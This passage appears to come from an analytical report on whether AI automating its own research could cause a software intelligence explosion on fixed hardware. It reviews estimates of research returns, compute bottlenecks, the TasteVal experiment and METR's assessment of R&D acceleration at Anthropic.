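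Economic productivity is even less like AI software, but the estimate for it shows a weakness in the method. Research effort in the United States grew by about 5.2% a year and productivity by 1.4%, so division gives an r of 0.27, close to the fitted value of 0.25. But the two series rose together so closely that 66 years of data were worth only about three data points for estimating λ and β separately. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ was zero, which would mean that the research they counted had no effect on productivity. Dividing one growth rate by the other assumes that the effort caused the progress, but in AI the rapid growth of computing power may have caused much of it.

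It is also hard to decide which researchers to count. Transformers depend on a technique called residual connections, which came from work on images, so counting only papers about language misses some of the research behind language models. Counting everyone in AI would include much irrelevant work. Specialist groups in a young field tend to grow faster than the field around them, so counting only specialists gives a lower r. Ho and Whitfill suspect that adding university researchers to their OpenAI measure would raise r for this reason.

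Eth and Davidson also estimated r for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7%, which gives an r of 4. They said to take this estimate with an "especially large grain of salt". They also thought that efficiency figures leave out much of the benefit of post-training and new abilities, each of which might double r. Their best guess for r was 1 to 4 under past conditions, and about 0.5 to 2 with hardware fixed.

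Ho and Whitfill's OpenAI measure suggests a larger reduction for fixed hardware. Since late 2022, language-model software had improved about threefold a year, while OpenAI's compute had grown 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold. Ho and Whitfill gave compute two-thirds of the weight because it made up roughly two-thirds of research spending. This weighting implies an r of 0.96 when staff and compute grow together. If compute stays fixed and only the amount of thinking grows, the simplest formula, Cobb-Douglas, counts only the one-third weight on thinking. Every estimate of r that counts both inputs then falls to a third of its value. The figure for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63, and all of Ho and Whitfill's other central estimates are also below 1.

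### Adjusting r from 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden simulated progress after AI takes over all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. They assumed that 30 equally able AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, could replace each human researcher. Their model uses a Cobb-Douglas formula that gives thinking and experiments equal weight. Because experiment compute is fixed, λ is replaced by an exponent p, which is λ times the one-half weight on thinking. They put λ at 0.6, so p is 0.3, and doubling the amount of thinking speeds up progress by only 23%.

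To estimate r, they started from Epoch AI's figure for image recognition and made five adjustments.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines, where new ideas may work | 1.7 |
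| Progress before full automation uses up some of the easiest gains | 1.2 |

Davidson and Houlden measured software by the number of equally useful AI copies that the same chips could run. A developer who makes training twice as efficient can train a more capable AI, which may be worth more than running twice as many copies of the old one. Small machine-learning experiments suggested that doubling training efficiency was worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. They settled on 2, which doubled r to 2.8. They then raised r to 4 to account for post-training, which can also make models think faster.

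The cut in r from 4 to 3 to account for fixed experiment compute is a judgement, and it could easily have been larger. Their formula gives thinking and compute equal weight, so if compute grew as fast as the workforce in the past, holding it fixed should halve r to 2. They made a smaller cut because the most informative experiments may be those close in size to the largest training runs. Developers cannot run many more of these than before, because the largest runs have grown along with the supply of chips.

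To adjust for the loss of larger machines, they compared two estimates of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every nine months. OpenAI held performance fixed, which excluded ideas that work only at larger scales, and found a doubling every 16 months. Multiplying 3 by the ratio of these doubling times, 9/16, gives 1.7.

For the last adjustment, Davidson and Houlden assumed that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its ceiling. With r at 1.7 and ten OOMs to go, each OOM of progress lowers r by 0.17. They expected about three OOMs of progress by 2030, so they subtracted 0.5, which left a final value of 1.2. They gave it a range of 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three in either direction.

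The result depends heavily on the first adjustment, the doubling for capability. Without it, the other adjustments would leave r at about 0.6. In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden estimated r from efficiency gains alone and got 1 to 2, which they took as a sign that r is fairly likely to exceed 1 even without capability gains. But that estimate leaves out the last three adjustments, which cut the main estimate from 4 to 1.2. If the same proportional cuts apply, 1 to 2 becomes 0.3 to 0.6. Their case for an r above 1 on fixed hardware therefore depends on a more capable AI being worth many extra copies. That is plausible, but nobody knows how many copies a given gain in capability is worth.

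### Ten doublings at three values of r

Davidson and Houlden assumed that software, measured in useful copies, had recently doubled every three months. They started from Epoch AI's finding that training efficiency doubled every eight or nine months, shortened this to six months to allow for post-training, and halved it because capability gains count double. They then assumed that full automation would initially make software progress eight times as fast. The first doubling would take 3/8 of a month, or about 11 days, and each later one would take

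2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before. At r = 2.4, with p at 0.3, this is 0.89, so each doubling takes 11% less time. At r = 1.2 it is 0.97, and at r = 0.6 it is 1.15. The table leaves out the ceiling for now.

| r | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 11 days | 4 days | 2.3 months |
| 1.2 | 11 days | 8 days | 3.2 months |
| 0.6 | 11 days | 40 days | 7.6 months |

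Ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain, would take two and a half years at the recent rate. Even at r = 0.6, when progress is slowing, they take less than eight months. For a gain of this size, the initial speed-up matters more than r, because even at r = 1, with no further acceleration, ten doublings would take under four months.

A thousandfold gain in this unit is much less than three OOMs of effective compute. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software accounts for half of AI progress and more chips for the other half. A year of overall progress at recent rates therefore equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings, which equals only about a year and three months of overall progress.

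The value of r matters much more over a full year. At r = 0.6, AI would complete between 12 and 13 doublings in the first year, equivalent to about 1.6 years of overall progress. Even with an initial 32-fold speed-up, the largest Davidson and Houlden considered, it would make only 2.7 years of progress. At r = 1, an eightfold speed-up would last all year and yield four years of progress. At r = 1.2, the formula gives infinitely good software after 11 months, and at r = 2.4 it does so after just over three months.

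### The effect of a ceiling

In the full simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 after software has covered only a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, counted in doublings, and progress slows from then on. If r starts at 2.4, it reaches 1 after 58% of the distance. Davidson and Houlden say that r might fall much sooner, for example if large gains need experiments too big for the available chips. It might instead stay high until software is within an order of magnitude of the ceiling.

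With every input at its median, including a ceiling 11 years of progress away, AI would complete about 35 doublings in the first year. That is a little over four years of overall progress, hardly more than the initial eightfold speed-up would give if it lasted all year. The pace would rise by about 30% over the first 15 doublings and then fall back. AI automation therefore produces a large jump in the rate of progress in the median case, but only mild acceleration afterwards.

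Davidson and Houlden then ran many simulations with different combinations of inputs.

| Progress at recent rates | Gained within one year | Gained within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years | 57% | 41% |
| At least ten years | 18% | 12% |

They rounded the first column to about 60% and 20%. These figures summarize their judgement more than they report findings about AI. For example, 58% of their runs started with r above 1 because they chose a range that extends by the same factor above and below 1.2. Making ten years of progress in one year usually requires both a distant ceiling and a value of r that stays high for a long time. They thought making thirty years of progress in one year would require either thirty orders of magnitude of room for improvement or a kind of progress that effective compute does not measure.

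Davidson and Houlden also tested whether retraining would change the results. An AI that improves every week cannot take three months to train its successor, so developers would have to use some efficiency gains to shorten training. In Eth and Davidson's example, a developer uses a thirtyfold gain to cut training time to a third and train the model with ten times as much effective compute. Davidson and Houlden's simulation used up one extra doubling of software each time the pace doubled, and the results barely changed. When they had AI take over research gradually instead of all at once, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%. They attribute the increase to the higher r and more distant ceiling they had chosen for an earlier starting date.

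A more basic problem is that the growth equation may not apply to such sudden changes. As Ho and Whitfill point out, economists designed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. It sets no firm limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel, which implies that an unlimited number could make unlimited progress in five minutes. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a version in which extra researchers help less if the software has not yet caught up. In a July 2026 report, summarised on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, he argues that the difficulty of dividing up research and recombining the results could delay an explosion even with millions of virtual researchers. Such limits would mostly reduce the initial speed-up, which accounts for most of the progress in the median case.

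### Capability and efficiency as separate conditions

Davidson and Houlden's model assumes that a better AI is equivalent to some number of copies of a worse one. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's October 2026 paper instead divides AI research into many tasks, only some of which AI can do. A fixed number of people do the rest, and the stock of chips is also fixed.

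In this model, AI can improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Doing a task better counts as efficiency because, in the model, one excellent piece of work on a task is equivalent to several adequate ones.

Efficiency cannot make up for a lack of capability, because people still have to do the remaining tasks. How much this holds research back depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more work on one task can replace work on another. If σ is below 1, the tasks complement each other, so a shortage of work on any of them slows down the whole. With L human researchers and AI able to do a share α of the tasks, research can never exceed the output of

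L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

human researchers, however efficient the AI becomes. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ, AI that can do half the tasks can multiply research by at most about six. If it can do 90% of them, the limit is about 370. To sustain an explosion, AI has to keep taking over tasks quickly enough for this limit to outpace the rising difficulty of new ideas.

Greater capability cannot make up for a lack of efficiency. Suppose a developer has 100 human researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of 1,000 more. If the AI learns new tasks, the developer can spread its work over more of them, but the total output never exceeds that of 1,100 researchers. Efficiency gains raise this limit by letting the same chips do the work of more researchers. Without those gains, the workforce stays the same size while the problems get harder, so progress slows.

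An explosion therefore requires both of these ratios to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort)

The first is the familiar r, applied to the cost of running AI instead of training it. In the long run, the smaller of the two determines whether progress speeds up.

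### Estimating the two returns

Tadepalli's central estimate is that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grows about 2.4-fold. Converted to continuous growth rates, these are 0.92 and 0.86, and their ratio gives efficiency returns of 1.07. This is barely above the threshold, and the 95% interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52.

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do, so Tadepalli estimated capability from METR's time horizon measurements. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributed 46% of this growth to software and the rest to growth in training compute, which would not continue on fixed hardware.

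Tadepalli used the time people take on the tasks in METR's tests to convert longer horizons into a share of work. The task lengths suggest that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work it could not yet do. With these figures, capability returns are 3.45 (interval 0.60 to 8.22). The 60% is based on only 15 tasks, which take people more than four and at most 18.5 hours. Using all the tasks longer than one hour would lower capability returns to about 1.4, which is still above the threshold.

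To see how the uncertainties combine, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs at random from plausible ranges. Capability and efficiency returns both exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Only capability returns did so in 37%, only efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in 7%. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of the draws, so efficiency is the more likely bottleneck.

The 49% is the share of draws that produce an explosion, not the probability of one. Tadepalli chose the ranges for those draws to cover the published evidence, and different ranges would give a different share. Because the central estimate of efficiency returns is close to 1, a small change in the data can move many draws across the threshold for an explosion. The data also come from years when people did most of the research and the supply of chips was growing fast. Tadepalli's summary calls an explosion "plausible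 but uncertain", and the model doesn't support a more precise conclusion.

The largest uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves. Learning this rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, while learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of draws in the fastest fifth.

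The central rate combines very different estimates. Tadepalli gave half the weight to an estimate based on inference prices and split the rest among three based on training. The inference-price estimate alone implies efficiency returns of about 1.4. One of the training estimates, drawn from Gundlach and colleagues' work, includes only improvements whose benefit does not grow with scale, and alone it implies returns of about 0.1. Omitting it would raise the central estimate of returns from 1.07 to about 1.3, but it may be the most relevant of the three for an AI that must keep working on machines of the same size.

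The choice of whose research to count matters at least as much. Tadepalli says that research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grow by only about 23% a year. Using that figure instead of the leading companies' growth would raise the estimate of efficiency returns to more than 4, while counting experiment compute as part of research effort lowers it to 0.8. The data also cover different periods. The staff figures begin in late 2022, but the main efficiency figure covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

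The model also leaves out some routes to an explosion. It assumes that people always keep some of the tasks, so it does not describe fully automated research. If AI could do everything, the capability condition would presumably no longer apply, leaving only the efficiency condition, which held in 56% of the draws. If AI had much better judgement than any person about which ideas to pursue, the model would count this only as a gain in efficiency on that one task. Such judgement might matter far more, because choosing the right direction can make all the other work more productive.

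The model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute needed to train their successors or test their ideas. This is its most serious omission, and it makes an explosion look easier than it may be. Even if both returns were above 1, a shortage of chips for experiments could still stop the explosion. Tadepalli had little evidence on the related question of how well AI can substitute for people in research. The closest was *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which estimated how easily researchers and compute can replace each other and got opposite answers from two versions of its model.

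## Whether software research is held back by a lack of chips

AI researchers usually cannot tell whether an idea works until they have trained models to test it, and training takes chips. If AI did all the thinking, developers could soon have far more ideas than they could test. Davidson and Houlden allowed for this by giving thinking and experiments equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas formula. But in that formula, enough extra thinking can always make up for experiment compute staying fixed. If that is wrong, software progress cannot go beyond a certain speed without more hardware.

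### The speed limit on a fixed stock of chips

Economists describe how well one input can replace another with the constant-elasticity formula:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In AI research, Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute, L is the amount of thinking and α is the weight on compute. Y, K and L all equal 1 today. The parameter ρ sets the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is 0, σ is 1 and the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is negative, σ is below 1 and each input is of little use without the other.

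If ρ is negative and the chips stay fixed while the amount of thinking, L, grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the pace of progress approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights (α = 0.5), this limit is 2^5, or 32 times today's pace, when ρ = −0.2, and 2^2, or four times today's pace, when ρ = −0.5.

| ρ | σ | Pace with 1,000 times the thinking | Limit with equal weights | Limit with two-thirds weight on compute |
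|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 | none | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 | 58 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 | 7.6 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 | 2.3 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.5 |

Davidson reports in Forethought's essay on compute bottlenecks that economists' estimates of ρ for other industries run from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, those values give limits from just under twofold to about a hundredfold. One estimate for American manufacturing puts σ at 0.7, which gives a fivefold or sixfold limit. Researchers at Epoch AI argued that a σ this low in AI research would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

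The last column uses Ho and Whitfill's weight for compute, which is based on compute's share of research spending. This weight lowers the limit from 32-fold to less than eightfold, so the weights matter almost as much as ρ.

Duplicated effort lowers the limit further. Davidson and Houlden's eightfold speed-up from full automation assumes a λ of 0.6, 900 times as much thinking and a ρ of 0. If ρ is −0.2 and the other assumptions stay the same, progress is only four times as fast, and even unlimited thinking would make it no more than eight times as fast.

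A bottleneck also changes the condition for progress to keep accelerating. Whitfill and Wu worked out the condition assuming that experiment compute is fixed. If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, r times the weight on thinking has to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, the acceleration lasts only if new ideas get easier to find as software improves. They consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find, since research would then accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers.

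### Reasons to expect a higher limit

Davidson doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes by about a factor of two, while a software explosion would change the ratio of thinking to compute by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones has suggested this is because people eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Fast-thinking AI might reorganise its research in days or weeks.

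The estimates also describe what happens when a factory hires more workers of the same kind. They don't cover workers who are cleverer or think faster, and an AI developer would have both. Davidson thinks it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers could speed up progress less than tenfold. They could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise every step of training. They could also learn from smaller experiments, which have no obvious equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

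His most important reply is that better software reduces the compute needed for research experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, a developer can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for acceleration is again that r exceeds 1.

A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs. When software improves, developers make the largest runs more ambitious, so better software does not let them run more near-frontier experiments. Davidson replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet software progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against a very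 strict bottleneck. The evidence is weaker for individual companies, which may have increased their research compute about as fast as their largest runs.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argued against the formula itself, based on how much compute has grown. He estimated that the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight OOMs in the 13 years since AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, while research labour had grown by only three or four. If neither input could replace the other, adding more of one of them should have had almost no effect at some point in that period. For example, if ρ is −0.4, the two inputs are evenly balanced today, and labour has grown by three OOMs, then doubling the number of AI researchers in 2012 would have sped up progress by less than 1%. Companies should also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on chips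 as chips got cheaper, but that share grew.

Davidson found this argument against the simple formula persuasive and saw it as another reason to put ρ above −0.2. He thought the argument was weaker if K stands for the number of near-frontier experiments, since that number has not changed by many orders of magnitude.

Another of Greenblatt's arguments also applies to this version. He imagined a company with OpenAI's chips whose employees think a tenth as fast as people, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median one. If that company would make progress about a tenth as fast as OpenAI, it would be a strange coincidence for the benefits of better thinking to stop at exactly the human level. A defender of the bottleneck could reply that the slow company would have more chips than it could use, whereas human researchers already ask for more. That is possible, but the slow company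 could presumably still use its spare chips to search automatically through many designs.

Davidson concluded that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, so a bottleneck would matter little until AI had increased the amount of thinking by several orders of magnitude. Judging by the table, it would matter somewhat sooner, since with 1,000 times the thinking, progress at ρ = −0.2 is only a third as fast as at ρ = 0. He gave a 10–40% chance of gaining at least five orders of magnitude of effective training compute in under a year without new hardware.

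### What four companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research directly, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to keep costs down should increase its compute per employee by σ%. They could therefore estimate σ from how compute per employee changed with relative prices.

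On this basis, σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. That is how they should behave if compute can easily replace thinking, in which case thinking should also be able to replace compute.

The second model replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which is research compute divided by the compute of the company's training runs. It gives an estimated σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, so the estimate is best read as zero, which would mean that extra thinking does not help without more near-frontier experiments. The two models give different results because a unit of compute became cheaper over the decade, while a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because the largest runs grew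 faster than prices fell.

It is difficult to choose between the models. If raw compute were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed the estimate, and it changed it completely. This favours the second model, but its data are much worse. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute at every company. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warned that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The assumed ratio also looks doubtful because Epoch AI later estimated that final runs for released models took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024.

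The first result is also less firm than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu restricted the data to 2020 onwards, σ fell to 1.49. When they changed how they calculated the price of compute, it fell to 0.89, which would make thinking and compute complements. They described all these results as qualitatively similar, but whether σ is above or below 1 matters for a lasting explosion. It matters less for a fast takeoff, because with equal weights, a σ of 0.89 still allows research to become about 300 times as fast.

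### Ideas that work only in large training runs

A lack of chips could also hold back progress by making good ideas useless. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme example:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is the model's capability, A is the quality of its algorithms and T is training compute. While A is less than T, capability rises in proportion to A. Once A reaches T, capability is T², and better algorithms can't raise it until the developer gets more compute.

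Real algorithms are not this extreme, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much past progress came from ideas whose benefit grew with scale. If that is typical, a developer with a fixed stock of chips will find fewer useful ideas than past progress would lead us to expect.

Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found ideas that suit large runs because they expected runs to keep getting larger. Those researchers had little reason to look for algorithms that would help only someone short of compute, or for designs that would need a million times more compute than anyone had. An AI with fixed hardware would look for better ways to use it, as university researchers with few chips already do.

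A leading developer would also have an enormous amount of hardware, even if that amount stayed fixed. It could not use ideas that work only in runs larger than its own, but it could still use any idea that works at its present scale, though testing these ideas would be difficult. If final runs take a tenth of R&D compute, the rest would be enough for nine more sets of runs of the same size, or about 900 experiments each 1% as large. Millions of AI researchers would have to share those 900 experiments or learn to predict large runs from much smaller ones.

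Training time is another constraint. With three-month runs, a developer can make only a few generations of models a year. If the number and type of chips are fixed, halving the length of a run halves its physical computation, so software has to become twice as efficient just to produce an equally capable model.

This slows a takeoff but doesn't stop it. If the first run takes three months and each later run takes half as long as the last, five runs fit into less than six months. The fifth run uses a sixteenth as much computation as the first, so four doublings of software efficiency, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, go toward making up the difference. If software improves by three orders of magnitude in that time, 1.8 remain for greater capability. Smaller runs also reduce the benefit of innovations that work better at scale. An innovation whose advantage grows with compute as fast as the transformer's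 did over LSTMs would lose about two-thirds of that advantage in a run a sixteenth as large.

Some improvements require no retraining. Developers can add post-training to an existing model, give it better tools or make it cheaper to run, and Davidson points out that a software explosion needs only one route that is not short of compute. Whether these routes go far enough is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR test in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found some gains cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while people kept finding improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

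### How much better research has to get

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also covers bottlenecks other than experiments. Human labour could hold research back if AI lacks judgement about which ideas to pursue. Training compute and data could limit how capable the models become, and the supply of chips to run AI researchers could limit how much thinking they do. If AI speeds up only some parts of the work, progress may accelerate only temporarily. For instance, if two processes each use half of a developer's compute and AI cuts the compute one of them needs to almost zero, total efficiency only doubles.

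Cunningham and colleagues reduced the question to how much a slightly better model raises research effort, which a developer could measure. They compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Gaining one point takes about 17% more effective compute. They estimated that algorithms and research inputs had both grown about threefold a year, which makes r equal to 1. Progress can then sustain itself if a model that is one point better raises research effort by at least 15%.

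Their rough estimate of the actual increase is 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. The estimate spreads that fourfold gain over the 16 points.

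Different assumptions could reverse this comparison or strengthen it. If r were 2 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 8%, which is below the estimate. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it measures people's productivity instead of total research effort. If labour has a weight of 55% and experiment compute the rest, as in a formula of Greenblatt's, a fourfold gain in productivity raises research effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5% per point. However, the benefit of an extra point is probably rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

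### What researchers report

Several people have asked AI researchers how much AI progress would speed up with better or more plentiful thinking. In a survey of eight researchers that Davidson cites, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. If the respondents assumed that the company's chips stayed the same, and chips and thinking have equal weights, a sixfold speedup requires ρ to be above about −0.4. At lower values, even unlimited thinking would speed up progress less than sixfold. The survey addresses the right question, but eight guesses about a hypothetical company are weak evidence.

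Surveys of what AI already contributes are larger but harder to interpret. In a METR survey from early 2026, technical workers estimated that AI had raised their productivity 1.4-fold to twofold. Reviewing an Anthropic risk report in May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the wording and framing of its questions, and noted that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

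Anthropic also reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered what this implies if other work is the bottleneck. If engineers used to spend half their time coding, and each project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, then making coding instantaneous would only double the number of projects they could complete. An eightfold rise in code therefore suggests either that they have found ways to replace other work with code, or that much of the extra code adds little, as may happen when engineers test more ideas but find good ones only about as often as before.

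None of these reports separates the effect of AI's help from the effect of having more chips. Anthropic's staff had more experiment compute in 2026 than in 2024, and some of the extra code would have been pointless without that extra compute. OpenAI provides more informative evidence. In July 2026 it said that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Those chips could have run experiments instead, so OpenAI evidently thought that more AI labour was worth losing some experiments, though the share may have been tiny at first.

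### An experiment with compute held fixed

If AI can choose better experiments, it needs fewer of them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this ability with eight research tasks, such as choosing training data for a small language model. The AI being tested chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one in every trial, carried out the experiments. Each attempt could use one H100 for up to 40 hours of compute time within 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

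Claude Opus 5.5 needed about 17 hours on average to match what the best expert achieved in 40, making it 2.3 times as efficient with experiment compute (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). On these tasks, its judgement therefore had the same effect as 2.3 times the computing time, or about eight months of recent growth in the world's AI chips. The leading models' efficiency had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

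TasteVal separates thinking from compute better than the other evidence does, because everyone had the same chip for the same time. It also includes a small test of whether more thinking can replace compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think much longer between experiments, its efficiency was 1.38 times as high. The interval for this ratio, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, so the test is consistent with no gain.

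The compute limit did not include the AI's own thinking, although on a fixed stock of chips that thinking would use up some of the compute. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, of which at most $100 paid for the H100. Saving 23 hours of computing time was worth less than $60, so the AI cost more to run than it saved. In an experiment on thousands of chips, the same amount of thinking would cost almost nothing compared with the chips. It is unknown whether the AI's judgement would be as good at that scale, and TasteVal cannot test whether results from one chip carry over to near-frontier runs.

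The rapid improvement was also in how quickly models reached an expert's score. The quality of their final results doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. None of the 540 AI submissions used a method with an entirely new component, and most of the better ones combined published techniques. None of the experts' submissions used an entirely new component either, so this is little evidence that people are more inventive. But if progress on fixed hardware eventually depends on new kinds of algorithm, TasteVal provides little evidence about how fast AI will find them.

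Each task also came with a quick and reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert baseline, although the experts had been able to see their scores.

As an illustration, Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into Cunningham and colleagues' model. If AI directed all research, better choice of experiments would make progress self-sustaining over most of the plausible range of the model's remaining unknown parameter. If a third of research spending still went to people, progress would be self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range, and nowhere in it if experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. The calculation assumes that the choice of experiments improves as fast in large-scale research as it did in research on a single chip.

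### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence about a leading developer comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

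The central estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the earlier scores of Anthropic's models might be too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so messier work may not have sped up as much.

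Outsiders cannot fully check the conclusion. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR said that much of this evidence could support several interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models to be low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

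METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up. This counts against the possibility that Anthropic had simply trained unusually large models, which would produce a jump in capability that soon fades. But developers also use compute for experiments, and Anthropic could have run many more of them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, they have twice as many ideas to test, and a sensible company will give them about twice as much compute. In Greenblatt's formula, the pace of progress is proportional to

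labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

so doubling both inputs doubles the pace, with 55% of the gain coming from labour and 45% from compute. When Tadepalli applied this split to METR's 80%, AI's own share of the speed-up fell to 44%. Compute accounted for 36%, and the remaining 20% had no explanation. On a logarithmic scale, 44% of a doubling is a factor of 1.36, so with the same R&D compute as before, AI's help would have made progress about a third faster instead of twice as fast.

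Tadepalli had no figures for the growth in Anthropic's R&D compute and inferred it from the company's incentives. The inference is weaker if extra chips were hard to get. For AI's share to be as high as 80%, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold each time the company doubled its use. Some of METR's interviews support Tadepalli's account. One researcher said that code no longer held the work back and that only ideas and compute did.

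Zvi Mowshowitz drew a more alarming conclusion in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). He wrote that a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, and stressed that METR had seen no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. METR expected no serious shortage of compute for experiments over the next twelve months. Tadepalli thinks this is because Anthropic can keep moving chips to research or buying more, which a developer with fixed hardware could not do.

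## How quickly existing and planned hardware can be acquired

A developer that runs short of chips for AI research can try to move some from serving customers to research, probably within days. Renting or buying chips that are already running takes weeks, installing newly delivered chips takes weeks or months, and building data centres to house more usually takes years. In the earlier inequality, H + S + N ≥ G, chips moved from serving customers count towards H and all the others towards N.

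### The world's AI chips and who has them

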